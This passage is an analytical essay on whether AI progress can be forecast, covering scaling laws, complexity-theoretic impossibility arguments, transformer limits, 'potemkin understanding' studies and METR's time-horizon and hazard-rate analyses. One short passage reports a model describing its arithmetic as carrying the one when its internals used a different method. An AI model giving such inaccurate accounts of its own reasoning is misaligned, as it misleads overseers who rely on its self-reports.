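The loss falls by 0.088, or about 4 percent. The geometric mean probability that the model gives the correct next token rises from 13.9 to 15.2 percent. This takes about a hundred times as much computation, because computation is proportional to parameters times data. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes a little over three years.

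The gain looks larger when compared with the most that scaling could achieve. Chinchilla's loss is 0.157 above *E* and the larger model's is 0.069 above it, so the extra computation removes more than half of the loss that scaling can remove.

But how much loss is left to remove is uncertain. The standard error of *E*, a measure of how far off the estimate is likely to be, is 0.03, which is tiny compared with a loss of 1.97 but almost half of the 0.069 that remains for the larger model. Hoffmann's original estimate of *E* was 1.69, which would leave Chinchilla 0.23 above it. A formula can therefore predict the next model's loss quite accurately without accurately predicting how close that model is to the limit.

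Later work mostly supports using the law to plan training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed Hoffmann's advice to increase parameters and data in equal proportion. *Skaling* (2026) proposes another formula. On one large set of results, its errors were about a third as large as the law's when predicting the loss of models bigger than those in the data, but the two formulas had similar errors on the predictions furthest beyond the data.

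Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found a scaling law even in models with 4 million parameters, but they had to try many combinations of training settings at each size. They saw no law with 16 combinations and needed 256 to get an accurate one. The smooth curve therefore describes models whose settings have been carefully tuned, and a bigger network without that tuning may not follow it. Genewein and colleagues call scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, but note that simple ones sometimes break down.

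### How much a small drop in loss can matter

Kearns points out that the original scaling laws are about how accurately models predict text like their training data, whereas AI researchers have always wanted intelligent behavior. The two are connected because the internet is full of arguments, calculations and explanations, and a model that predicts these better is better at modeling the products of thought. The important question is how much thought a given drop in loss represents.

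Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that a small drop in loss can reflect a large gain in understanding. A network trained to predict text first learns which letters and words are common, then spelling, grammar and which topics go together, all of which lower the loss considerably. After that, it can improve only on passages where grammar and familiar associations aren't enough, such as the next step of an argument. Branwen concluded that the last bits of loss require the deepest understanding. He compared them to decisions in life, where most of what people do in a day is as easy as picking up a mug or walking down stairs, but one bad decision among millions can put someone in prison.

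Chinchilla's results fit this argument. A network that gave the same probability to each of about 32,000 possible tokens would have a loss of 10.37, the natural logarithm of 32,000. Scaling can bring this down to 1.82 at best, and Chinchilla reached 1.97, so it had captured 98 percent of what is predictable in text. Yet it answered only about two-thirds of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects on which guessing scores 25 percent. A year later, GPT-4 answered 86 percent correctly. Apart from whatever better data contributed, that improvement has to come from the last 2 percent.

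The same arithmetic supports the critics. If a model can capture 98 percent of what is predictable and still lack something important, a model that captures 99 percent may lack it too. Ilya Sutskever has used the example of a detective novel that reveals the murderer's name on the last page. Suppose the novel has 130,000 tokens and six suspects. A reader who thinks all six are equally likely has a loss of 1.79 on the name, and one who has solved the case and is 90 percent sure has a loss of 0.11. Averaged over all the tokens in the novel, solving the case lowers the loss by only 0.000013. The tenfold increase in parameters and data lowers it by nearly 7,000 times as much, and a model could achieve all of that reduction without getting better at working out who the murderer is.

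Some of the last 2 percent consists of facts that a larger network can memorize without deep thought, such as the birthplaces of minor footballers and the prices in old catalogs. Branwen's argument holds only if understanding becomes a more efficient way to reduce the loss than memorizing more of these facts. That is plausible for arithmetic, where one method replaces millions of separate answers, but less clear for an insight that a writer has once in a career.

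### Rare skills come late

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a theory of the order in which networks learn. They suppose that predicting text requires many separate facts and skills, which they call quanta, and that at any time a network either has a given one or doesn't. In their theory, the network learns the most useful ones first. If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount each time it is needed, the most useful skill is the one needed most often. They also assume that these frequencies follow a power law, in which the *k*-th most common skill is needed in proportion to *k*^−(1 + *a*). Word frequencies follow a similar pattern, with a few words used constantly and a great many used rarely.

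The scaling law follows from these assumptions. Once a network has learned the first *n* skills, the loss it can still remove comes from the remaining skills. That loss is proportional to the sum of their frequencies, which is roughly the integral of *k*^−(1 + *a*) from *n* to infinity, or (*n*^−*a*)/*a*, so it falls as *n*^−*a*. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to *N*, which gives the term *A*/*N*ᵃ in the scaling law.

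For *a* = 0.34, close to the value in the corrected fit, halving the remaining loss takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many skills. The thousandth skill comes up about one ten-thousandth as often as the first, and the millionth about one hundred-millionth as often. A model therefore learns a skill late if predicting text rarely requires it, however important the skill is in life.

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 tasks. In each task, the network receives 100 binary digits and must output whether three particular digits contain an odd or even number of ones. The three digits differ from task to task and are not identified for the network. Task frequencies followed the power law, so some tasks were far more common than others. The networks learned each task quite suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss over all 500 fell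 smoothly.

Real language models don't fit the theory so neatly. In models with up to 6.4 billion parameters, Michaud and colleagues found that predictions of most individual tokens improved at several different sizes, as if many skills contributed to each. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which extends the theory, suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and at the same time. The corrected scaling law is also hard to reconcile with the theory's simplest version, which predicts an exponent for data of *a*/(1 + *a*), or about 0.26. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate it at 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02. So the theory's details are probably wrong, but training could still favor whatever is often useful.

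This favors the missing-mechanism view less than it may seem to. If the missing process is a single, very general one, as Thane Ruthenis thinks, it should help a little with many predictions, and networks should learn it early. If they still lack it after trillions of tokens, either it is less useful for predicting text than one would expect, or training can't find it. The theory leaves out the second possibility because it assumes a network will learn every skill on the list once it has enough examples and parameters.

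### Why some abilities seem to appear suddenly

If networks learn skills one at a time, some abilities should appear suddenly even though the loss falls smoothly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. They called these abilities emergent. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that the jump often comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, and successively larger models get each digit right 50, 70 and 90 percent of the time. They get the whole answer right 3, 17 and 59 percent of the time, so steady progress on the digits looks like a jump if researchers count only fully correct answers.

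Someone who needs the sum needs all five digits, so the jump is real for practical purposes. The finer measure is better for forecasting because it can show progress before the ability becomes useful, but it doesn't always help. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier study in which as few as 39 percent of tasks improved predictably with scale, and other work showing that better measures remove only some of the irregularity. On some tasks larger models do worse, and on others performance falls and then rises as models grow.

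Lourie and colleagues cite research showing a more reliable pattern, that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design. But researchers have to train a model to a given loss before they can find out which abilities go with it. They can correctly forecast that the next model will reach a loss of 1.886 without knowing whether it will be able to run a laboratory.

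### How reinforcement learning changes the order

The order in which a network learns skills during pretraining depends on what people happened to write. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers choose the problems, so a skill that web pages call for once in a hundred million tokens, such as giving up on a line of proof that isn't working, can come up in every problem. A rare skill therefore no longer has to come late, which makes scaling laws for pretraining a poor guide to what a fully trained model will be able to do.

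But reinforcement learning has its own bias, against answers the model rarely gives. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of *p*. In pretraining, the text contains the answer, and the adjustment toward it is proportional to 1 − *p*, so it is largest when *p* is small. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the average adjustment is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), because the model has to produce the answer before training can reward it. Pretraining's adjustment is therefore twice as large when *p* is one half, and a million times as large when *p* is one in a million. This means pretraining can teach a model to do something it almost never does, provided that examples exist.

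Reinforcement learning also has a different scaling curve. Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues studied it in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They found that as computation increases, a model's success rate follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, and then leveling off. With some training methods, the success rate leveled off higher than with others, while many changes in method only made training faster. More computation may therefore bring a model close to a ceiling that a different method would raise, and the current method's curve can't be used to predict how high the new ceiling would be.

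### The claimed proof of impossibility

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they have proved that creating human-like cognition by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could handle realistic cases. For example, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about a thousand steps when *n* is 10 and about 10³⁰ when *n* is 100.

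They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. The engineer can collect error-free examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Any learning method is allowed, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The engineer also knows that a suitable program exists and fits in the available memory, and only has to find one. The standard for success is very low:

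Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *A*(*s*) is the program's response to situation *s*, *B*ₛ is the set of human-like responses to it, and *B* is the set of all possible responses. The fraction |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is the chance that a random response would be human-like, so the program only has to beat chance by ε(*n*), where *n* is the length of the situation's description. This margin can shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*. The method also doesn't have to find such a program every time.

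According to the theorem, no method can do this in a reasonable time. It relies on the standard assumption that there is no fast way to solve a large family of problems called NP-complete. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of a related conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis. But the theorem's assumption is weaker than that conjecture and could hold even if the conjecture is false.

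The proof shows that a fast learning method would also solve a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable. Hirahara's problem starts with strings of binary digits, each paired with a 0 or a 1. Either a short, fast program can predict the paired 0 or 1 perfectly, or no short program can do noticeably better than guessing, and the problem is to decide which is true.

If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, the engineer could apply it to the strings, treating them as situations and each 0 or 1 as the behavior. The engineer would test the resulting program on new examples and repeat the whole procedure several times to allow for bad luck. If the best program did better than guessing, a perfect program would have to exist, and if it didn't, a perfect program almost certainly would not. The engineer could then solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is impossible under the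 standard assumption, so no such learning method can exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, or even a single human capacity such as language. They call such systems "decoys" and think the systems seem human-like only because people don't test them strictly enough.

### The structure of real data

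In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that the proof doesn't establish this conclusion. In Hirahara's problem, the examples can follow almost any pattern that a fast program could produce, including patterns as hard to work out as a good cipher. The proof shows that no method can learn all such patterns, which researchers already knew. It doesn't show that human behavior follows one of the hard patterns.

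One could replace human behavior in the proof with the labels of photographs in ImageNet without changing the mathematics. The proof would then show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, although a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. It would show the same for learning to judge whether a picture is light or dark on average. A problem that is hard in general can be easy in particular cases. For instance, completing sudoku grids of any size is NP-complete, but even a huge grid is easy if only a few squares are empty.

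Guerzhoy also considers repairing the proof by assuming that people can carry out any algorithm in their heads, so that their behavior would include some of the hard patterns. But people have limited working memory and do long calculations on paper. Learning may be much easier if the data include what they write down. Otherwise, the learner may face an artificial problem, like predicting coded messages without the key.

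A successful proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design that suits pictures. Children learn to behave like people from a modest number of examples, so some inborn set of biases must suit human behavior. This doesn't show that engineers can find it. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human-like behavior is feasible, only that nobody has proved it infeasible.

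This objection seems decisive. Even without it, the theorem would be an odd argument for the missing-mechanism view. It covers every learning method anyone could invent, so researchers who discovered the missing mechanism would face the same barrier. The theorem is also about imitating people, while most of the dispute is about what systems can do.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a similar point about definitions of general intelligence. It proves that if every possible mixture of tasks is allowed, a system's lowest average score equals its score on its worst task, because one of the mixtures consists entirely of that task. Nearly everyone would score zero by that standard. The paper concludes that nobody can define general intelligence as exceeding a fixed average score on every possible mixture of tasks. Anyone who claims that a system has general intelligence has to specify which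 tasks count, just as anyone who claims that learning is impossible has to specify what the learner is trying to learn.

Some arguments that machines can't have general intelligence don't rely on the theorem. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that people are complex systems whose behavior no mathematical model can capture, and that nobody will be able to build the models needed to cope with open-ended environments. They dismiss rising test scores, partly because models have often trained on the test questions. But people cope with open-ended environments using brains of limited size, so the world's complexity alone can't make the task impossible. A machine may also be able to do what a mind does without a model of the mind, as Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without a model of his brain. And training on test questions can't explain a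 new mathematical proof that a computer has checked.

### What transformers can compute

Some narrower proofs do apply to language models. A transformer produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all the tokens at once, so the network does many computations in parallel but only a few in sequence. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with realistic limits on numerical precision can compute no more in one pass than a class of circuits called TC⁰, whatever values training gives its parameters. These circuits have a fixed number of stages, however long the input is.

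If someone shuffles five cups many times and describes each move, working out where the cups end up seems to require following the moves in order. If a widely believed conjecture about TC⁰ is true, any given transformer will fail at this in a single pass once the list of moves is long enough. But a model that writes out its reasoning can note where the cups are after each move and read its notes back. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much writing out reasoning helps, assuming small changes to the standard transformer design.

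| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most what TC⁰ circuits can |
| About log *n* | Only slightly more |
| About *n* | Also anything that requires tracking a fixed number of possible arrangements, like the cups |
| Any power of *n* | Everything that an ordinary computer can do in a number of steps limited by a power of *n* |

Adding layers also helps. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) showed that a transformer can follow problems like the cups if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the problem's length, so doubling the number of moves requires only a few more layers.

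A transformer's fixed number of layers limits what it can compute, but developers have largely overcome this by training models to reason in writing. A transformer could therefore in principle compute any process that today's models lack, unless human thinking does something that ordinary computers can't do in a reasonable time. But even if suitable parameters exist, training may not find them.

In the puzzle with binary digits, Michaud and colleagues had networks find which 3 of 100 digits mattered, out of 161,700 possibilities. If 50 of the 100 digits matter, there are about 10²⁹ possibilities. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), by Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah, explains why ordinary training fails on large versions of this puzzle. Training makes small corrections that reduce the error, but a guess that includes 49 of the 50 digits does no better than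 a completely wrong one, so the corrections contain almost no information about which digits matter. No practical number of extra parameters would fix this. But a different method, solving a set of simple equations, finds the 50 digits from little more than 100 examples in a fraction of a second.

This clearly fits the missing-mechanism view, since one kind of learning easily finds something that another can't find at any practical scale. But the remedy can be different training data rather than a new kind of learning. Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved in 2022 that networks can learn the puzzle efficiently if the training examples also include intermediate results, such as the answers for smaller groups of the digits that matter.

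Nobody knows how much of human thinking resembles this puzzle. Language doesn't seem to, since a model that has learned a little grammar predicts better than one that has learned none, and each further bit of grammar improves its predictions. Scientific discovery may be closer to it, because a theory that is nearly right can look no better than a wrong one until its last part is worked out.

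## Do language models fail differently from people, or only more often?

Suppose two children each get 12 of 20 subtractions right. One makes careless slips all over the page. The other gets every problem that involves borrowing wrong, and writes that 52 − 37 is 25, because this child always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger. The first child needs to take more care, while the second needs to learn how to borrow. In the 1970s John Seely Brown and Richard Burton identified dozens of such faulty methods from schoolchildren's wrong answers alone.

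If a language model has trouble with the same problems as people but fails at more of them, it may just be less reliable, and further training tends to improve reliability. If it fails where a person with its other abilities never would, it is probably using a different process. Those failures still wouldn't establish that the model is missing a mechanism unless they persisted with more training.

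### Right definitions, wrong examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Marina Mancoridis, Bec Weeks, Keyon Vafa and Sendhil Mullainathan, starts from the reason exams work for people. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can catch every misunderstanding. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that no person would, they could pass the same exam without understanding. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

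In one of the researchers' examples, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB verse the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then filled in a missing word in such a verse with one that didn't rhyme, and when asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said that it did not.

The full study covered seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 percent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to recognize examples of the concept, write new ones and edit existing ones. The models misjudged a little over a quarter of the examples, a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing gives 1. The failure rate was 0.40 for both writing and editing examples.

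People also recite definitions they can't apply. Around 1990 the physicist Eric Mazur found that many of his Harvard students could state Newton's third law and still thought that a heavy truck pushes harder on a light car than the car pushes back. We can't tell whether 0.55 is a sign of a different process without knowing how people who give correct definitions do on the same examples. GPT-4o's bad rhyme is stranger than the students' mistake, because the model could already identify the word as wrong.

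The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and most answered without long reasoning. When the researchers checked whether models agreed with their own examples, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which do reason at length, contradicted themselves far less often than GPT-4o. Training models to reason at length, which is now standard, therefore seems to reduce at least this kind of inconsistency.

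### Predicting orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately in the early 1600s, and Isaac Newton explained them with a law of gravity almost eighty years later. Newton's law also covers falling apples and the tides, which Kepler's descriptions do not. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Mullainathan and two colleagues asked whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

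Researchers trained a transformer on the paths of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, and used a formula-searching program to find the law its answers followed. The program produced a meaningless formula containing sines, and the formula changed when they used a different sample of solar systems. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when applied to a learner that was given the planets' true masses, positions and speeds. Three leading language models of 2025, given some of the forces and asked to predict the rest, also failed to follow Newton's law, though all of them had certainly encountered it in their training text.

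The experiment shows that accurate predictions don't require knowing the underlying law, but it is less clear that people are any different. Astronomers predicted the planets' positions for some 1,400 years with Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles, which contained no forces either. The network's training didn't reward it for finding a force, because a planet's recent path is enough to predict its next position. The network was also small and had trained only on orbits. However, a person did eventually find the law, and the experiment gives no reason to think that more orbits would have led the network to it.

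### Evidence that models and people work alike

A model that reasons in writing produces more tokens for some problems than for others, and researchers can compare the number of tokens with the time people take. Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave the same problems to reasoning models and to volunteers, whose answers they timed. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, within each of seven types of problem, the problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. The pattern also held across types. Arithmetic took people the least time and the models the fewest tokens, while the ARC puzzles, in which one has to infer how a colored grid changes, took the most of both.

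The result is striking because nobody designed the models to match people in this way, but almost any step-by-step method takes more steps on a harder problem. Long division takes both a child and a mechanical calculator more steps when the numbers are longer, and that doesn't show that the calculator works like the child. The agreement between types of problem is better evidence, because arithmetic and colored grids have no common measure of size. De Varda also warned against taking the written reasoning at face value, since it often contains errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right. He thinks the real computation probably takes place inside the network in some form other than language.

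Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a more direct attempt to reproduce human behavior. They further trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on more than ten million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur then predicted the choices of people whose data it had not been trained on, and in nearly every experiment its predictions were more accurate than those of the specialized models that psychologists had built. It also predicted choices well in experiments whose story or structure the researchers had changed.

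Critics answered that a model can predict people's choices without making them the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur's short-term memory and found that it could repeat 256 digits, whereas people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some experiments with an order to choose option A, and Centaur often still picked what people had picked under the original instructions. Apparently, it had learned which answers people tend to give and could produce them without relying on the question. Llama also predicted people's choices less well before the extra training, which suggests that language models don't make human-like choices by default.

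Researchers can also compare processes by looking inside the network. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that one of the company's models added two-digit numbers by combining a rough estimate of the sum with an exact calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. A commenter on *What LLMs lack*, a post on an AI safety forum, cites this as a sign that models imitate human descriptions of thinking instead of reporting how they reached the answer. People are also often wrong about how they reached an answer, but adults who say they carried the one usually did.

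The post lists planning, handling new situations, combining knowledge from different fields and ignoring irrelevant information among models' main weaknesses, and argues that people need consciousness for all of these. People can drive a familiar route without it, and most have arrived home with no memory of the trip. The post draws on global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. In this theory, many specialized processes in the brain work separately, and a thought becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. The post argues that a transformer has too little room for this, because it picks each token based on a few thousand numbers.

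In July 2026, however, Gurnee and colleagues reported a structure inside language models that resembles a global workspace. If models have one, they don't lack that component, though theirs may be too small or may not do what the brain's does. A commenter had already objected that models were improving on the listed weaknesses, so the weaknesses might not come from a difference in kind.

### How METR measures what models can do

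Most of these studies concern short questions. For long tasks, the best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and paid skilled people to do them. The shortest took a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer ones, making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster, took about eight hours. They then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted this curve:

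*S*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *S*(*t*) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and β measures how steeply this chance falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, and METR calls *h* the model's 50 percent time horizon. A horizon of one hour means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people an hour, though the model may need only minutes.

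Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. In METR's data, it is 4 minutes for GPT-4 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group in 2026. The horizon depends on whom METR timed, though. On a few problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The horizon also depends on the kind of work. In a January note, METR (2026) reported that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when models have to use a computer by looking at the screen, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

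### The shape of the curve

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why agents succeed less often at longer tasks. Suppose an agent has the same risk of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task would take a person. A two-hour task is then like two one-hour tasks in a row, so an agent that succeeds half the time at one hour will succeed a quarter of the time at two. The agent's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is therefore a half-life. This is Douglas and Bricken's arithmetic for long tasks in another form, and it implies that agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

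The theory predicts that *t*₈₀/*t*₅₀ should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.32, where *t*₈₀ is the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time and *t*₅₀ the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *t*₈₀ was 15 minutes and *t*₅₀ was 59, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He also noticed that people did better than a constant risk would predict. They succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks. With a constant risk, they would succeed about 0.4 percent of the time (0.5⁸) on 12-hour tasks, which are eight times as long, but they succeeded more than 20 percent of the time.

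A slightly more general formula allows the risk to change as a task goes on:

*S*(*t*) = 0.5^((*t*/*t*₅₀)ᵏ)

If *k* is 1, the risk of failure is constant. If *k* is below 1, the risk falls over time, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Ord withdrew his half-life theory in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because Gus Hamilton had fitted this formula to METR's data and found *k* below 1 for every model. The value was near 0.6 for most models and about 0.37 for people.

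In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) used the comparison to help argue that models lack some human mental functions. They calculated *k* from the ratio *t*₈₀/*t*₅₀, which was about 0.3 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and has been about 0.2 since GPT-4. Their figures give the following success rates.

| | *k* | A tenth of *t*₅₀ | *t*₅₀ | Ten times *t*₅₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 1 | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
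| Models since GPT-4 | 0.68 | 87% | 50% | 3.6% |
| People | 0.36 | 74% | 50% | 20% |

Because people have a lower *k*, a person does worse than a model with the same *t*₅₀ on short tasks and better on long ones. Mineault and colleagues attribute the advantage on long tasks to people's ability to recover. People learn during the task, have sudden insights, find that a problem looks easier after a break, and notice when they are getting nowhere.

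Between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, *t*₅₀ grew 240-fold, but *k* barely changed. The researchers conclude that developers have made each step more reliable without changing how models get through long tasks. If they are right, this may be the best numerical evidence that models fail differently from people, because the pattern of failures persisted even as the score improved enormously.

However, Kwa and colleagues found signs that the pattern did change. They read a sample of failed runs and sorted them by cause. In 12 of 31 runs, GPT-4 had repeated an action that had already failed, while OpenAI's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32. The number of runs abandoned too early rose from 8 to 16. The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks. But repeating a failed action is the kind of failure to recover that the researchers have in mind, and it became much rarer while *k*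 stayed about the same. So *k* may not be a good measure of recovery.

### How METR measured people

Mineault and colleagues estimated the human value of *k* from only two points: a success rate of 50 percent at about 90 minutes and 20 percent at 16 hours. Sixteen hours is 10.7 times 90 minutes, so the 20 percent in the last column of the table nearly repeats the second point. The 74 percent for short tasks is an extrapolation. Hamilton's value of 0.37 also comes from METR's data, so it is not an independent check.

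METR hired these people to measure how long tasks take, not to study how people fail. It paid bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others, so struggling contractors had reason to guess or to quit for a task where they could earn more. Others lacked the expertise or stopped for no clear reason. Kwa and colleagues had expected a human horizon of about eight hours, because they paid people for up to eight hours per task, but the result was 1.5 hours. They consider this artificially low and warn that it isn't directly comparable with models' horizons. The pay limit also makes the value at 16 hours doubtful, because anyone who finished a task that long within the paid time took at most half its rated length.

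Differences between people can also produce a low *k*, even when nobody's risk falls. Suppose everyone's risk is constant, but half of the contractors have a half-life of 25 minutes and the other half have one of 12 hours. On 90-minute tasks, 8 percent of the weaker group and 92 percent of the stronger group succeed, or 50 percent overall. On 16-hour tasks, almost none of the weaker group and 40 percent of the stronger group succeed, or 20 percent overall. These are exactly the two human values. No one in this example recovers from a mistake, but the combined group has a *k* of 0.36. Ord warned about this in his first paper. METR fits a separate curve for each model, so mixing abilities doesn't affect the models' curves in the same way.

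### How the choice of formula affects the gap

The models' value of *k* also has problems. METR estimates *t*₈₀ from its fitted curve, which has a different formula from the one with *k*. The two formulas nearly agree in the middle of the curve but not at the ends. With a *t*₈₀/*t*₅₀ of 0.19, the average that Mineault and colleagues used, the formula with *k* gives models a success rate of 3.6 percent on tasks ten times as long as *t*₅₀, while METR's gives 13 percent. Putting the two human values into METR's formula gives 21 percent for people, so the gap between people and models on long tasks becomes 21 to 13 instead of 20 to 3.6, with the same data. Hamilton found that METR's formula fitted slightly better. Ord slightly prefers the other because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he says it is unknown which is right.

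Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people also matter, because they can make some long tasks count as short and the curve look flatter than it is. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might lower the best models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by about 20 percent, though both corrections are very uncertain and could be zero. Together, they would raise a ratio of 0.19 between the 80 and 50 percent horizons to 0.33, almost exactly what Ord's half-life theory predicts. So the evidence that models' risk isn't constant could be mostly due to measurement error.

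Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for models than tasks that take 2. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both grew tenfold. GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes was near the bottom of that 2-to-30-minute range, so part of the 240-fold growth required little improvement.

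### Does the risk really fall during a task?

Even a perfectly measured curve can't show that a model's risk falls as it works, because each point comes from different tasks. Some one-hour tasks are easy for a model and some are nearly impossible. The short tasks it fails are mostly hard, and the long tasks it completes are mostly easy. This alone makes the overall risk appear to fall with length, as it did with the two groups of contractors.

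Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, made this precise. If the formula fitted to a collection of tasks gives a *k* of 0.68, the value within each task could be 0.68 or anything higher, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. The risk within each task could therefore be falling, constant or rising.

Running the same task several times can help show whether failures are random or concentrated in particular tasks. Suppose an agent completes half of a set of one-hour tasks. It may have an even chance on each task, or it may always complete half of them and never the rest. If researchers run every task twice, both runs will succeed on about a quarter of the tasks in the first case and on half of them in the second. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83 percent of METR's sets of repeated runs, all the runs had the same outcome. If the runs had been independent,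 they would have agreed about 60 percent of the time. Models' failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks, more like those of the child who couldn't borrow than those of the careless one.

Zhao used the repeated runs to estimate *k* within tasks. If the risk is constant, two runs both succeed on tasks of a given length as often as a single run succeeds on tasks twice as long. In general the factor is 2^(1/*k*), which is more than two if the risk falls during a task and less than two if it rises. For the best models in METR's newer data, the median factor was about 1.4, which corresponds to a *k* of nearly 2 and a rising risk. Zhao found no model for which the data clearly showed a falling risk. In METR's older data, the estimates for each of the five best models clearly showed that the risk doesn't fall, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches.

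The evidence for a rising risk is much weaker than the evidence against relying on the curve. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with actual people, the result was no longer clear for any of the ten best models in the newer data. The method also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that a long task is like a short one continued for longer. If long tasks are harder per minute, the method will give the same estimate even though nothing changes during the task. The paper is a preprint by a single author, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics. Zhao recommends giving models and testers the same task at several lengths, which would settle the question more directly.

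Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested a simpler case in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models the plan and all the facts they needed, so the models only had to carry out a long series of easy steps. Models got worse at each step when the text so far contained mistakes, and this happened to larger models too. But *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which describes the experiment, notes that when Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, reasoned in writing first, its accuracy stayed fairly stable up to the hundredth step. A person who has made a few slips in a column of sums isn't usually much more likely to make another, so the earlier models did fail in a way that people usually don't. Adding parameters alone didn't correct this, but training models to reason at length largely did.

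### The longest tasks and the newest models

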